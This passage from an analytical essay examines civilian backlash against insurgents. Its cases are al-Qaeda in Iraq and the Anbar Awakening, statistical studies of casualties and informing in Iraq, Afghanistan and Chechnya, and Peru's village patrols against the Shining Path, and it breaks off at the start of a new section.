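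Zawahiri wanted Zarqawi to change his conduct in five ways, which the *Zawahiri Letter Summary* sets out:

- share decisions with as many factions as possible, including tribal leaders
- avoid conflict with other jihadists
- stop disparaging religious scholars in public
- stop attacking Shiites
- avoid excessive violence, even where he thought it justified

Zawahiri's reasons were practical. He expected the Americans to leave Iraq sooner than people thought, and believed AQI would then need popular support to take power. He reminded Zarqawi that the Taliban had limited participation in Afghanistan's government to their own students and the people of Kandahar, and that other Afghans had not defended them when the Americans invaded. He agreed with Zarqawi that Shiites deserved to be attacked, but warned that most Muslims did not understand why and that a war on Shiites might bring in Iran.

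Atiyah, whom the Combating Terrorism Center later identified as Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, wrote to Zarqawi in late 2005, after the Amman bombings. He confirmed that Zawahiri's letter was authentic and gave more specific orders than it had. Zarqawi was to consult bin Laden and Zawahiri before he made war on Shiites, carried the fight into neighbouring countries or mounted any very large operation. He was also to consult Sunni clerics and tribal leaders, even hypocritical ones, and must not kill any who had a following. Atiyah added that sending messengers to the leadership in Pakistan mattered more than operations like the Amman bombings.

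Atiyah assumed that AQI depended on ordinary Sunnis. He counted a Muslim public "harboring us, supporting us, sympathizing with us" among its strengths, and he warned that the movement would probably fail if it wasted this support. But the restraint he wanted was temporary. He told Zarqawi to smile at people "even if you are cursing them in your heart", and said Zarqawi could treat his opponents differently once he had the power.

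American forces found Atiyah's letter in the house where Zarqawi died, so Zarqawi had probably read it. His group carried on as before, killing tribal elders in January 2006 and bombing the Samarra shrine in February. The two letters show that al-Qaeda's leaders expected AQI to lose support because of its violence. They are much weaker evidence of how much support AQI had already lost, because both writers were far from Iraq and had trouble getting news from it.

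### Four attempts that failed

Biddle and colleagues reconstruct the earlier revolts mainly from interviews with American officers. In early 2004 the Albu Nimr, a large tribe in Anbar, offered to fight AQI in return for money, weapons and support. The Americans assigned about a dozen special forces soldiers to work with the tribe, while most other troops in the province concentrated on Fallujah. AQI counterattacked in mid-2004 and killed many tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed.

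In the spring of 2005 the Albu Mahal tribe, based around al-Qaim near the Syrian border, formed a force called the Hamza Brigade with some of the Albu Nimr. By May it was asking the Americans for help. They launched an operation near al-Qaim but did not coordinate it with the brigade, whose leaders complained that nobody was protecting them. By September AQI had driven the brigade out of the town.

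That autumn, American special forces recruited the Desert Protectors, partly from the remains of the Hamza Brigade. The programme eventually supplied perhaps 1,000 recruits to the Iraqi army and police. It failed for a different reason. When the coalition insisted that the recruits serve away from home, about a third resigned and the programme largely broke up.

The Anbar People's Council was the closest precursor to the later revolt. Seventeen tribal elders founded it in November 2005 and sent their men into the local police. Its members included many disaffected insurgents. In January 2006 AQI killed seventy people by bombing a recruitment drive at a police station. By late January it had also killed almost half the founding elders, and the council disbanded by the end of the month.

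These cases fit Kalyvas's account of why a protector matters. The tribes had turned against AQI and were willing to take risks, but AQI could find and kill their leaders faster than anyone could defend them. Its selective attacks on the elders worked. An observer who judged the tribes' opinions by their behaviour in February 2006 would have seen little sign of revolt and might have wrongly concluded that they supported AQI.

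A shortage of American soldiers does not fully explain the failures. During the last two attempts there were 150,000 to 155,000 in Iraq, more than was usual before 2007. But most lived in large fortified bases and patrolled in vehicles, so they were slow to reach tribesmen under attack, and Iraqis who wanted to talk to them had to do it where AQI could see.

### The Awakening

The Anbar Awakening began in September 2006, when Abdul Sattar Albu Risha, a sheikh from a smaller tribe than the Albu Nimr, agreed to help American forces around Ramadi, Anbar's capital. In return, their commander, Colonel Sean MacFarland, protected the sheikh's men. MacFarland was one of a few officers who had begun moving troops out of the big bases to live among the population.

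The revolt in Anbar began before any of the American reinforcements known as the surge arrived. In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced that about 30,000 more soldiers would go to Iraq under a new commander, General David Petraeus, who made methods like MacFarland's standard across the country. Most of the extra brigades went to the Baghdad area, and only a few extra troops went to Anbar, according to Middle East Forum's *Assessing the Surge in Iraq*.

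As the movement spread, the Americans signed contracts with local armed groups, whose members became known as the Sons of Iraq. By the end of 2007, more than 200 contracts covered 100,000 members. The usual pay was $300 a month, which would come to about $30 million for the whole force. Most had joined after April 2007, when surge troops were already arriving.

Many of these men were former insurgents who could identify AQI's members, safe houses, bomb workshops and roadside bombs, information an army can rarely get on its own. Every group that changed sides made the remaining fighters easier to find, which gave those fighters a stronger reason to seek a deal too.

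AQI fought back as it had before. It bombed checkpoints and recruitment drives, and in 2007 it killed Sattar, the movement's founder. This time American troops often came to the defenders' aid, and the movement survived. The Sons of Iraq also wanted protection from the Shiite-led government, and many of their leaders asked American commanders to keep Iraqi forces out of their areas.

In their summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, Biddle and colleagues warn against the idea that the Americans had won Iraqi hearts and minds, and see no sign that uncommitted civilians decided to back the government. Counter-mobilisation damaged AQI, and the people who mattered most were armed men who had fought beside it and then took their weapons and knowledge to the other side. The GIA also lost armed allies, but few of them went on to work so closely with the enemy's army.

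### Testing the surge

Violence in Iraq fell quickly in 2007, from more than 1,700 civilian deaths in May to around 500 in December. Biddle and colleagues investigated whether the Awakening, the surge or both caused the decline. They used American military records of 193,264 violent incidents between February 2004 and December 2008, together with a separate count of civilian deaths. They also interviewed seventy coalition officers, whose experience covered 22 of the 25 districts where 90% of the 2006 incidents took place.

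They relied on the four failed revolts to argue that the Awakening needed the surge. To find out whether the surge needed the Awakening, they looked at 38 military areas where they knew the month in which the Sons of Iraq had formed. For each area they drew one trend line through the monthly number of incidents in the three months before that date and another through the three months after. They expressed the trends as a percentage of the area's worst month, so if that month had 200 incidents, a fall of 5 percentage points a month means that the number of incidents dropped by ten each month.

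"Testing the Surge" concludes that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary to reduce the violence and that neither was sufficient. On average, violence was falling by 2.5 points a month before the Sons of Iraq formed and by 5.8 points a month afterwards. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. The paper calculates that at the earlier rate, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the last surge brigade left in July 2008.

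Biddle and colleagues draw particular attention to the 19 areas where violence was still rising when the Sons of Iraq formed, because it began to fall in every one. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages for the other 19 areas, which follow from the published figures, show the opposite pattern:

| Areas | Number | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence rising beforehand | 19 | +7.1 points | −9.8 points |
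| Violence not rising beforehand | 19 | −12.1 points | −1.8 points |
| All areas | 38 | −2.5 points | −5.8 points |

In areas where violence had been falling steeply, the decline slowed to almost nothing once the Sons of Iraq appeared. This doesn't mean they made matters worse, since there was less violence left to reduce and a few extreme months are usually followed by more ordinary ones. In areas where violence had been rising, this second effect also makes the Sons of Iraq look more effective than they were.

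The average for all 38 areas is a fairer test, and it still shows violence falling more than twice as fast after the Sons of Iraq formed. The fall was at least 1.9 times faster for every period length from one to twelve months. The main difficulty is that violence in Iraq as a whole began to fall in May 2007, so an area where the Sons of Iraq formed around then would probably have improved anyway. The study has no comparable set of areas without Sons of Iraq, so it cannot show how much of the fall would have happened without them.

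In two of the fourteen areas that did not fit the theory, both in Diyala province, violence fell before the Sons of Iraq formed. The coalition had sent about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops to the province, and troop density there was over three times the national average at the height of the surge. An army could evidently suppress the insurgents without a revolt, but only with a concentration of troops that the coalition did not have enough soldiers to match across the country.

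### Pay, Baghdad and the surge alone

American pay, which some accounts treat as the cause of the Awakening, does not explain why this revolt survived when the earlier ones failed, since those had also involved offers of American or Iraqi government money. Pay may help to explain why the Awakening grew so large. It surely helped to keep 100,000 men on checkpoints, and some of them may have joined mainly for the money.

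Another explanation is that Sunnis were losing the civil war in Baghdad and needed the Americans to save them. After the Samarra bombing, the Mahdi Army, the militia of the Shiite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, advanced district by district through western Baghdad. By mid-2007 it had emptied perhaps half of a Sunni area that had been home to more than 1.5 million people. Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US "Surge" in Iraq?* counts the Shiite victory among the critical causes of the fall in violence, along with the Sons of Iraq and Sadr's August 2007 ceasefire.

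Fear of defeat may well have brought many Sunnis in and around Baghdad into the movement. Biddle and colleagues accept that it could have mattered at least as much as American pressure, since Sunni insurgents could still inflict heavy losses on the Americans but could not hold ground against the Mahdi Army. But this fear cannot explain the original quarrel in Anbar, because the province had hardly any Shiites and all four failed revolts there began before the Samarra bombing.

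According to a related theory, the killing stopped because Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived side by side. Biddle and colleagues reply that the Mahdi Army used each district it had cleared as a base for attacking the next, and still had plenty of Sunni districts to attack when the violence fell. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of "Testing The Surge," Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) objects that they wrongly treat the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle over territory. Even if the critic is right about Baghdad, separation would not explain the decline in Anbar, which had no mixed population to separate and was the most violent province for much of the war.

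There are reasons to doubt that the surge alone reduced the violence. It added less than 15% to the total number of coalition and Iraqi forces, and half of that increase consisted of Iraqis, who were much less effective. Violence had also generally peaked before the surge, according to Minkov and Tikuisis's *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*. When the Sons of Iraq formed in the 38 areas, violence there still averaged 97% of its late-2006 level, so insurgents had little reason to think they had already lost. They may still have changed sides because they expected the surge to defeat them. Biddle and colleagues, who interviewed only coalition officers, admit that they cannot rule this out without better evidence of what Sunnis were thinking.

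The case that AQI's own conduct started the revolt is fairly strong, since tribes rebelled repeatedly before the surge and before the defeat in Baghdad. But there is little reason to think this backlash would have defeated AQI by itself, because it had already failed several times.

### The return as Islamic State

AQI, which had renamed itself the Islamic State of Iraq in October 2006, survived its defeat. American troops left the country at the end of 2011. The Iraqi government, which had taken over responsibility for the Sons of Iraq, gave only some of them permanent jobs and arrested a number of their leaders. Meanwhile, the civil war in Syria allowed the group to gain new territory and recruits. It seized Fallujah in January 2014 and Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, that June. It then declared a caliphate across parts of both countries and shortened its name to Islamic State.

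Many Sunnis had come to fear the government more than the jihadists, but some of the tribes that had fought AQI resisted again. In the autumn of 2014, Islamic State killed hundreds of members of the Albu Nimr tribe around the town of Hit. Ten years after first approaching the Americans, the tribe was again fighting the group without adequate protection. The soldiers who had made its resistance effective had left. In Anbar, backlash contained the group for only about as long as someone armed, paid and defended the people who had turned against it.

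Islamic State's violence also brought in enemies who had never sheltered or supplied it. In August 2014 its massacres of Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, and its advance towards the Kurdish capital prompted American air strikes. A coalition formed that September and eventually had around eighty members. Its air power supported the Iraqi army and Kurdish forces, while Shiite militias, many with Iranian backing, also fought the group. These forces retook Mosul in July 2017, and a Kurdish-led force captured the group's last village in Syria in March 2019. Unlike the Awakening, which had relied on men who could expose AQI from within, this coalition could take territory whether or not residents had turned against Islamic State.

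## Whom civilians punish: district and survey data from Iraq and Afghanistan

Unlike the tribes of Anbar, most civilians can do little more than phone in a tip or keep quiet, and a case history can rarely show whether a particular bombing influenced that choice. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers and volunteers recorded attacks, civilian deaths and tips by place and date. Political scientists have used these records to test whether people who see one side kill civilians then help the other.

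### Civilian deaths and the next week's attacks

*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro 2012) tracked weekly violence in each of Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Its data on civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, which compiles press, hospital and morgue reports. Condra and Shapiro could place 59,245 of these deaths in a district. They used American military records to count 168,730 insurgent attacks, mostly on Iraqi government forces and the American-led Coalition.

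Condra and Shapiro studied collateral damage in Iraq, meaning civilians who died when insurgents attacked troops or when Coalition forces fought. They analysed sectarian murders and bodies found by the roadside separately. Their results therefore concern a mild form of indiscriminate violence, in which the attackers were usually aiming at someone else and the victims died because of where they were. A deliberate massacre might anger or frighten people more.

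The theory holds that insurgents depend on their neighbours' silence. If so, the Coalition should receive more tips after insurgents kill civilians, and the insurgents should be able to mount fewer attacks the following week. When the Coalition kills civilians, tips should fall and attacks should increase.

This is hard to test because civilian deaths do not occur at random. For example, aggressive army units may both kill more civilians and provoke more attacks. Condra and Shapiro therefore use the chance variation in how many civilians an attack kills. One roadside bomb may kill nobody while a similar one in the same district kills five people, depending on the path of the shrapnel and who happens to be walking past. Comparing what happens after each comes close to an experiment. Civilian deaths in a district were much less predictable than attacks. The correlation from one week to the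 next was 0.95 for attacks, but only 0.04 for deaths caused by the Coalition and 0.14 for deaths caused by insurgents.

The basic calculation compares changes from week to week:

change in attacks per 100,000 people = β × (previous week's change in deaths caused by the Coalition) + γ × (previous week's change in deaths caused by insurgents) + controls

Using changes in attacks and deaths removes lasting differences between districts. The controls allow for political shifts, such as the Awakening, in Sunni, Shiite, Kurdish and mixed areas. Condra and Shapiro estimated β at +0.0027 and γ at −0.017, so attacks rose after the Coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. As a check, they tested future changes in deaths, which did not predict current changes in attacks.

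The effects are small. An average insurgent-caused incident killed 3.7 civilians. In a mixed district of median size, with about 560,000 people, the estimates imply roughly 0.4 fewer attacks in the week after such an incident. (The paper's text gives 3.6 fewer attacks, which does not follow from its own estimates.) Mixed districts averaged about 21 attacks a week. The drop lasted only a week, while the increase after Coalition killings lasted two to five weeks.

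Part of the drop may reflect calmer weeks following unusually violent ones, a problem that also affects the figures on the Sons of Iraq. To address this, Condra and Shapiro compared weeks in which districts had similar recent histories of attacks. The estimated drop after insurgent killings stayed about the same size, but they could no longer rule out that it was zero.

The same comparison put the reaction against the Coalition at 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 people for each death, about sixty times the first estimate. At that rate, a typical incident with two deaths would lead to nearly one extra attack in an average district. Much of the gap may be due to one week in which the Coalition killed 655 civilians in a single district. Those deaths account for about half of the variation in Coalition-caused deaths, so the first estimate depends heavily on what happened in that district afterward.

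The types of attack give some support to the idea that information from civilians explains the changes in violence. After Coalition killings, insurgents made more gun attacks and planted more roadside bombs, both of which neighbours can expose. They fired slightly fewer mortars and rockets, which they can launch from a distance. A desire for revenge alone would not explain the drop in mortar fire. The pattern after insurgent killings fits the idea less well. The online appendix to *Who Takes the Blame?* shows that the statistically clearest drop was in suicide attacks, which Condra and Shapiro regard as hard for informers to prevent. Attacks also fell after killings by unidentified people, which is hard to explain if civilians punish whoever is responsible, although neighbours may have known who the killers were when the press did not.

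### Counting tips

Attacks are only indirect evidence of informing. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2021) measured informing directly, using declassified records of tips from 13 Iraqi provinces over sixty weeks in 2007 and 2008.

Iraqis could give tips through a national hotline, local phone lines, email or in person. The national hotline followed a British model from Northern Ireland (Shaver and Shapiro 2016, an earlier version of the paper). It received more than 5,000 calls a day, but three-quarters were harassment or death threats, partly because insurgents tried to tie up the lines. The study therefore counts only tips that officials judged useful. A typical province produced 24 of these a week.

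Each additional civilian casualty caused by insurgents led to about 0.2 more tips the following week. In weeks when insurgents killed civilians in a province, they typically killed four, which would mean about one extra tip, or 5% of the weekly average. A single tip could matter a great deal, since some led to the capture of weapons stores or prominent insurgents. Each casualty caused by the Coalition reduced the tips it received by about 0.64, but this result was statistically significant only in the weighted analysis.

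The method again relies on chance in who gets hurt. It works less well here because a typical province had about a million people, and chance differences between incidents partly cancel out over an area that large. The exact numbers also depend on the statistical model. In the 2016 version, the estimated gain from an insurgent-caused casualty was 0.5 tips. But the direction of the effect supports the theory, and tips measure informing directly, so here it doesn't have to be inferred from a fall in attacks.

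The records begin in June 2007, during the surge, so they cannot show whether Iraqis would have informed as readily when they had less protection.

### From tips to bombs in Afghanistan

*Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright, Condra and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent test, and covers a longer period and much smaller areas. It analyses 97,006 intelligence reports that civilians and other human sources gave to Afghan and foreign forces, week by week in 398 districts between 2006 and 2014. An average district had about 64,000 people and produced one report every two weeks.

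In the week after an insurgent attack that killed or injured civilians, the district produced about 0.18 more tips, or one more for every five or six such attacks. Wright and colleagues also found that more tips predicted more arrests, raids on safe houses and discoveries of weapons. Their estimates imply that troops cleared one more roadside bomb for about every 24 tips about such bombs, though they report one for every 12.

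This is the most complete evidence for the mechanism because it traces the effect from civilian harm to informing to insurgent losses. However, the records cover only attacks that government forces witnessed, so soldiers were always nearby and may have asked civilians for information afterwards. Wright and colleagues accept that such outreach could inflate their estimate. They also had no comparable records of civilians harmed by government or foreign forces, so their data on tips test only half of the theory.

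### When the killers are one's own side

In Iraq's Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular, Condra and Shapiro found no reliable reaction against insurgents who killed civilians. The clear effects were in mixed districts, where no sect or ethnic group made up more than 66% of the population. This suggests that people forgive, or at least tolerate, harm done by fighters they regard as their own. If so, a militant group may face the least backlash where it depends most on civilians.

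The evidence from Sunni districts is weaker than this summary suggests. The estimated drop in attacks was larger there than in mixed districts, but the estimate was too imprecise for Condra and Shapiro to distinguish it from zero. When they averaged attacks over the following month, they also found a statistically significant drop in Sunni districts, which they report in their appendix. The failure to detect a reaction among Sunnis in the weekly data therefore doesn't show that there was none. Mixed districts also had competing militias, which may have made it harder for any one group to frighten everybody into silence.

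A survey in the Pashtun heartland of Afghanistan's Taliban insurgency tested loyalty more directly. In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) examined how harm by each side affected support for the Taliban and for the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led foreign force. The 2011 version of the paper describes interviews with 2,754 men in 204 villages.

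Villagers who live among the Taliban may lie when a stranger asks what they think of the group, because an honest answer could get them killed. The researchers therefore used endorsement experiments, in which an interviewer describes a policy, such as prison reform, and asks how strongly the respondent supports it. Respondents are randomly assigned to hear only the policy, to hear that the Taliban support it, or to hear that ISAF does. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, a difference in their answers must come from the name. In a hypothetical example, if support averaged 3.4 out of 5 with no name and 3.7 with the Taliban's, the Taliban's endorsement would have raised support by 0.3 points. Nobody has to state an opinion of the Taliban, and the researchers learn about groups, not individuals.

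Men who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less and ISAF no more. In both cases, people seemed to react less badly if the side that had harmed them later tried to make amends, but few of ISAF's victims had received such help.

Lyall and colleagues explain this by a bias found in many psychology laboratory experiments. People tend to excuse harm by members of their own group as forced on them by the situation, but see harm by outsiders as proof of the outsiders' character. Insurgents therefore get a "home team discount". A man whose cousin is killed by foreign troops may conclude that foreigners care nothing for Afghan lives, but if a Taliban bomb kills the cousin, he may blame the foreigners for driving down that road.

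The study randomised the endorsements but not the harm. ISAF may have hurt more people in villages that already favoured the Taliban, in which case some of the difference in attitudes existed before the harm. The researchers adjusted for each side's control of territory and for earlier violence, and thought neither explained much of the pattern, but they could not adjust for everything. They also interviewed no women.

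Wright and colleagues report a more even pattern in a different survey of 86,524 people in 2013 and 2014. People who thought insurgents took too little care to avoid hurting civilians were 11 percentage points more likely to say they would very probably report a roadside bomb, while those who thought this of the government were about 9 points less likely. The survey extended far beyond the Taliban's heartland, so it included many people with no ethnic tie to the Taliban. It also measured opinions rather than personal experience of harm, and someone who already hated the Taliban would probably both accuse them of carelessness and promise to report their bombs.

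The lopsided attitudes in the Pashtun villages are consistent with the increase in tips. A man can report a bomb on the road his children use without wanting the foreigners to win, and a few extra informers will hardly change a village's average opinion. So insurgents can lose fighters and bombs through backlash even if they stay popular and their enemies become no more popular.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

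The Iraqi data suggest that an army that kills civilians faces more attacks. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite in Chechnya, where Russia fought a separatist insurgency. He studied 159 Russian artillery strikes that hit populated places between 2000 and 2005 and killed at least 265 people.

Lyall argues that soldiers chose their targets almost at random. Most of the strikes came from a base where soldiers fired at irregular times and places to make movement dangerous, without evidence that rebels were there. Many of the rest came from a base notorious for its soldiers' drinking, and one village leader said they fired whenever they got drunk.

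Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had escaped, matching them on population, poverty, altitude, earlier rebel attacks and other characteristics. Sharo-Argun, a mountain village where a shell killed one person in June 2005, was paired with Guni, which was about the same size and in an area under the same rebel commander. He then counted rebel attacks in the ninety days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others:

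effect of shelling = (1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51 attacks

This is a 24% reduction, or about 81 fewer attacks across all the strikes, with a plausible range from 28 to 136. Lyall suggests that shelling turned villagers against the rebels, who had brought danger on them and could not protect them, and that the rebels held back to avoid losing more support. This would be backlash against the side that had not fired. But he has no data on whom the villagers blamed, and the rebels may have lost supplies or moved away instead.

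The main dispute is over where the attacks went. Lyall found no sign that they had moved to villages within five kilometres. In *Random or Retributive?*, Siroky and a co-author draw on ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages and object that a short-term drop in attacks where the violence took place does not show that it worked. Lyall's count would miss a man who waits a year to avenge his brother or does so in another district. They also distinguish random violence from retribution, because people may react differently to a stray shell than to a reprisal for something their neighbours did.

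Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from ninety-day periods, and notes that he could not compare shelling with gentler methods. He thinks Chechnya is fairly typical of ethnic civil wars, but Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey, while the rebels shrank from at least 10,000 fighters to between 500 and 750 by 2005. Villagers who hated the Russians had few people to turn to. This fits Kalyvas's argument about protectors, and it gives little reason to think that a militant group can kill civilians without backlash when a strong army is within reach.

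### Knowing whom to blame, and having someone to tell

Wright and colleagues tested whether it matters that civilians can tell who attacked them by comparing attacks by weapon. Tips increased after insurgents hurt civilians with gunfire or roadside bombs, but did not detectably increase after they hurt civilians with mortars or rockets. Villagers can often see who is shooting from the next field, but a mortar shell may come from a kilometre away, and either side may have fired it.

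Even when the facts are clear, loyalty can affect whom people hold responsible. In 2010 the US Defense Department complained that insurgents caused 80% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan while Afghans held foreign forces accountable for all of them. The department had an interest in saying so, but the complaint matches what Lyall and colleagues found in the Pashtun villages.

People who blame the insurgents still need a safe way to act on that. Civilians can punish the Coalition for harming them by doing nothing, which is what most people do anyway, but to punish insurgents they have to take the risk of informing. In Iraq, insurgents stopped people at improvised checkpoints, searched their phones for calls to the authorities, and tortured and killed informers. When a survey in Baghdad asked people why they had not reported crimes they witnessed, the most common answer was fear of revenge.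 Some of the imbalance in whom civilians punish may therefore come from fear rather than loyalty. Fear of informing is a less convincing explanation for the Afghan survey, which measured attitudes and let respondents keep their own views hidden.

Anonymity makes informing less risky. Condra and Shapiro found that the effects in Iraq came mainly from the more urban districts, where more people could see what insurgents were doing and insurgents had more trouble identifying informers. Shaver and Shapiro cite other research in which insurgent violence in Iraq fell as mobile phone coverage spread. The Taliban tried to stop villagers from informing by phone. They ordered phone companies to switch off their towers at night, when villagers could call without being seen, and destroyed some of the towers.

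## Peru: village patrols against the Shining Path

In the 1980s, villagers in the Peruvian Andes formed armed patrols, the *rondas campesinas*, to fight the Shining Path, a Maoist party that had gone to war with the state in 1980. The party needed these villagers because its leader, Abimael Guzmán, planned to surround the cities with an army of peasants. The first villages revolted in January 1983, but the party kept expanding for years. By the early 1990s, the patrols and the army had driven it out of most of the central highlands.

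Peru's official Truth and Reconciliation Commission later investigated the deaths. Its *General Conclusions* (2003) give 69,280 as the most probable number of people killed between 1980 and 2000. *Truth Commission*, a profile of the inquiry by the United States Institute of Peace, gives a range of 61,007 to 77,552. The Shining Path caused 54% of the deaths reported to the commission, and a smaller rebel group caused 1.5%. *Informe Final de la CVR (Fascículo 2)* (2008), a booklet on the findings, attributes 37% to the state, counting the patrols together with the army, the police and paramilitary groups. These percentages apply only to reported deaths, while the estimated total also includes unreported ones.

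### Why villagers let the party in

The war began in Ayacucho, a poor highland region where over 40% of the reported victims died or disappeared. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *El PCP-SL entre 1983 y 1985*, a chapter on the party's early campaigns, many peasants there accepted the Shining Path or stayed neutral because it promised justice and equality. In the province of Huancasancos, it made rich villagers sweep the streets and punished people who had abused their power. Young people liked calling everyone "comrade" instead of "sir". The party had also recruited in schools for years. By 1982 its attacks had forced the police to abandon most of their rural posts, which left it with little competition.

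Relations between the Shining Path and villagers worsened in the second half of 1982. The party killed local officials and community leaders and replaced them with its own commissars. *Beyond Counterinsurgency* (Fumerton 2018) notes that this enraged the victims' relatives. Many of the commissars were teenagers who used their power to settle family quarrels. The party closed markets, told peasants to grow only what they needed for themselves, and stopped them from leaving their villages. It also demanded a quota of children from each community to train as fighters, and threatened or killed parents who refused.

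Most of the early killings were selective, and several of the grievances had nothing to do with killing. The first revolts, which came before the massacres, were therefore a reaction to the party's rule as a whole.

### Lucanamarca

In January 1983 the people of Huaychao, high above the town of Huanta, killed seven Shining Path members in response to the murder of community leaders. In February villagers in Sacsamarca got the local commanders drunk, then stabbed and stoned them to death. People in nearby Lucanamarca also killed the group's local leader. By then the Shining Path had killed at least seven people in Lucanamarca, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Final Report*.

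On 3 April about eighty members of the party attacked Lucanamarca. They killed 69 men, women, children and old people as they came down from the outlying farms. The attackers were punishing the community for its revolt and did not try to find the individuals responsible. The commission regards this as the first of the party's large indiscriminate massacres.

Guzmán defended the massacre in a newspaper interview in 1988. He admitted that there had been "excess", but said the main thing was to show the villagers that the party was a hard bone to gnaw. Yet minutes of a party conference in July 1983 record him privately telling his commanders that such a thing must never happen again, because it could do serious political damage. Óscar Ramírez Durand, another senior leader, later said that Lucanamarca was the signal to attack civilians and that the party began to lose support as a result. He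 was speaking from prison after falling out with Guzmán and had good reason to blame him, but the minutes suggest that Guzmán saw the danger too.

Some survivors went to fetch the army, and others murdered the parents of the dead party leader. But the villages that had revolted were acting separately, so the party could punish them one at a time. It attacked Uchuraccay, a neighbour of Huaychao, three times in 1983. Of the village's 470 registered inhabitants, 135 died. The Shining Path killed most of them, and patrols from other villages killed some. By the middle of 1984 the high country of Huanta was almost empty. The party had made enemies of these people, but most of the survivors were now refugees and could not fight it.

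### How the army delayed the break

The armed forces took charge of Ayacucho at the end of December 1982. Their commanders classed villages as loyal or "red", although many people in the red villages were obeying the Shining Path out of fear. Soldiers, marines and police then killed villagers on suspicion. The commission estimates that the two sides together killed 19,468 people in 1983 and 1984, 28% of the war's total deaths.

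The killings at Putis show the danger villagers faced if they tried to leave the Shining Path. In 1983 and 1984 the group moved villagers from this part of Huanta into the hills to keep them away from army patrols, and cut the throats of people it caught planning to escape. After about six months the army opened a base at Putis, and one group of villagers came down to surrender. By the commission's account, the soldiers made them dig their own graves and shot them. The dead at Putis numbered 117. One villager said of the period, "One comes and kills you. Another comes and beats you." In Kalyvas's terms, turning against the rebels did not make these people safer, because the state treated them as rebels anyway.

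The Shining Path deliberately left villagers exposed when the army approached, expecting the soldiers' abuses to create resentment it could exploit when it returned. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the army hit the party hard but that its indiscriminate repression "postponed the rupture" between the party and poorer peasants. The repression also failed to contain the war. Over the next five years the party spread through the highlands from Cajamarca in the north to Puno in the south. It had started the war with 520 members and sympathisers and grew to about 2,700 members.

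A comparison within Ayacucho supports the commission's conclusion. In the north, the Shining Path was much crueller to peasants than elsewhere, and several districts had organised against it by the end of 1984. In the centre and south, the army committed the worst massacres, including those at Accomarca in 1985 and Cayara in 1988. Villages there were reluctant to form patrols and did so only in the 1990s, under military pressure.

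But the two areas differed in other ways. The party had prepared its war more carefully in the centre and south, where it recruited through two important secondary schools. In parts of that area it also left more of the local authorities in place. So its support there might have lasted longer even if the army had behaved well. According to the chapter, repression often delayed the break, but not always, since in one northern valley peasants organised while the marines were at their most violent.

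### The first patrols

That valley was the Apurímac, a lowland area where settlers from the highlands grew coffee, cocoa and coca for sale. The Shining Path entered it in 1983 and won over some people with little or no land, but farmers who lived by trade rejected its subsistence economy. The marines arrived the same year and added to the killing. One peasant leader said of the valley, "They have already killed all the neutrals."

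In 1984 peasants from the hills marched down the valley under a military officer, collecting hundreds of others on the way. In June they and the settlers founded a defence organisation at the village of Pichiwillca, led by nineteen-year-old Antonio Cárdenas. The commission's chapter on the patrols, *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)*, describes how the organisation forced other villages to join and taxed drug traffickers to pay for guns and full-time fighters. By the middle of 1985 the Shining Path was in full retreat in the valley.

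That year, a party member claimed in a written account that 90% of the party's fighters in the region had deserted or fallen into enemy hands, and that some units had handed over their own leaders and joined the patrols. He blamed the patrols, but also comrades who had killed "left and right" on bad information and behaved like thieves. His figure is probably a guess, but a loyal member had little reason to invent the abuses, and he himself linked careless killing to lost support.

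Elsewhere, the early patrols were often the military's idea. The marines forced scattered communities into guarded settlements and made them form defence committees. Fumerton considers the armed forces the main reason patrols spread between 1983 and 1985, and found that they treated any village that hesitated to form a patrol as a rebel supporter. The committees often had little protection, and Shining Path members could still operate inside some settlements. In the valley around Huanta, young people left for the cities or the jungle to avoid serving.

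### The patrols return

Between 1986 and 1989, Ayacucho was relatively calm. The Shining Path had shifted its effort to other regions, and in July 1985 the army had replaced the marines in Huanta. The army killed more selectively and tried to improve relations with the population. Many patrols slowly fell apart.

In 1988 the party came back, demanding more recruits and more help from the villages. On 13 April forty of its fighters, backed by hundreds of peasants, attacked Pichiwillca. Patrols from another village and a detachment of marines helped drive them off. The patrols then spent two years retaking the valley and sent men into the highlands to organise others. By the end of 1989 nearly every community in Ayacucho's three northern provinces had a patrol. Even people in the valley around Huanta, who had resisted the marines' demands, organised in large numbers under the army.

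The army and the existing patrols still used beatings and murder to make people join. But the marines had used more violence in 1983 and 1984 with much less success, so the commission concludes that many peasants had also chosen to join this time.

In August 1989 the armed forces adopted a new strategy that distinguished friendly, neutral and hostile populations. Instead of just occupying territory, they aimed to win people over and destroy the Shining Path's village committees. The commission credits the strategy with encouraging the peasants' revolt. However, the patrols had already been growing again for over a year, so the strategy did not start the revival, though it may have sped it up. The change of 1985 is a likelier precondition, although no wave of patrols followed until the Shining Path returned three years later. Better treatment by the army seems to have made it possible for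 people to side with the state, and the party's new demands gave them a reason to do so.

The army's improvement was also limited. Its killings became fewer but more deliberate, and in these years Peru led the world in forced disappearances.

### A revolt over potatoes

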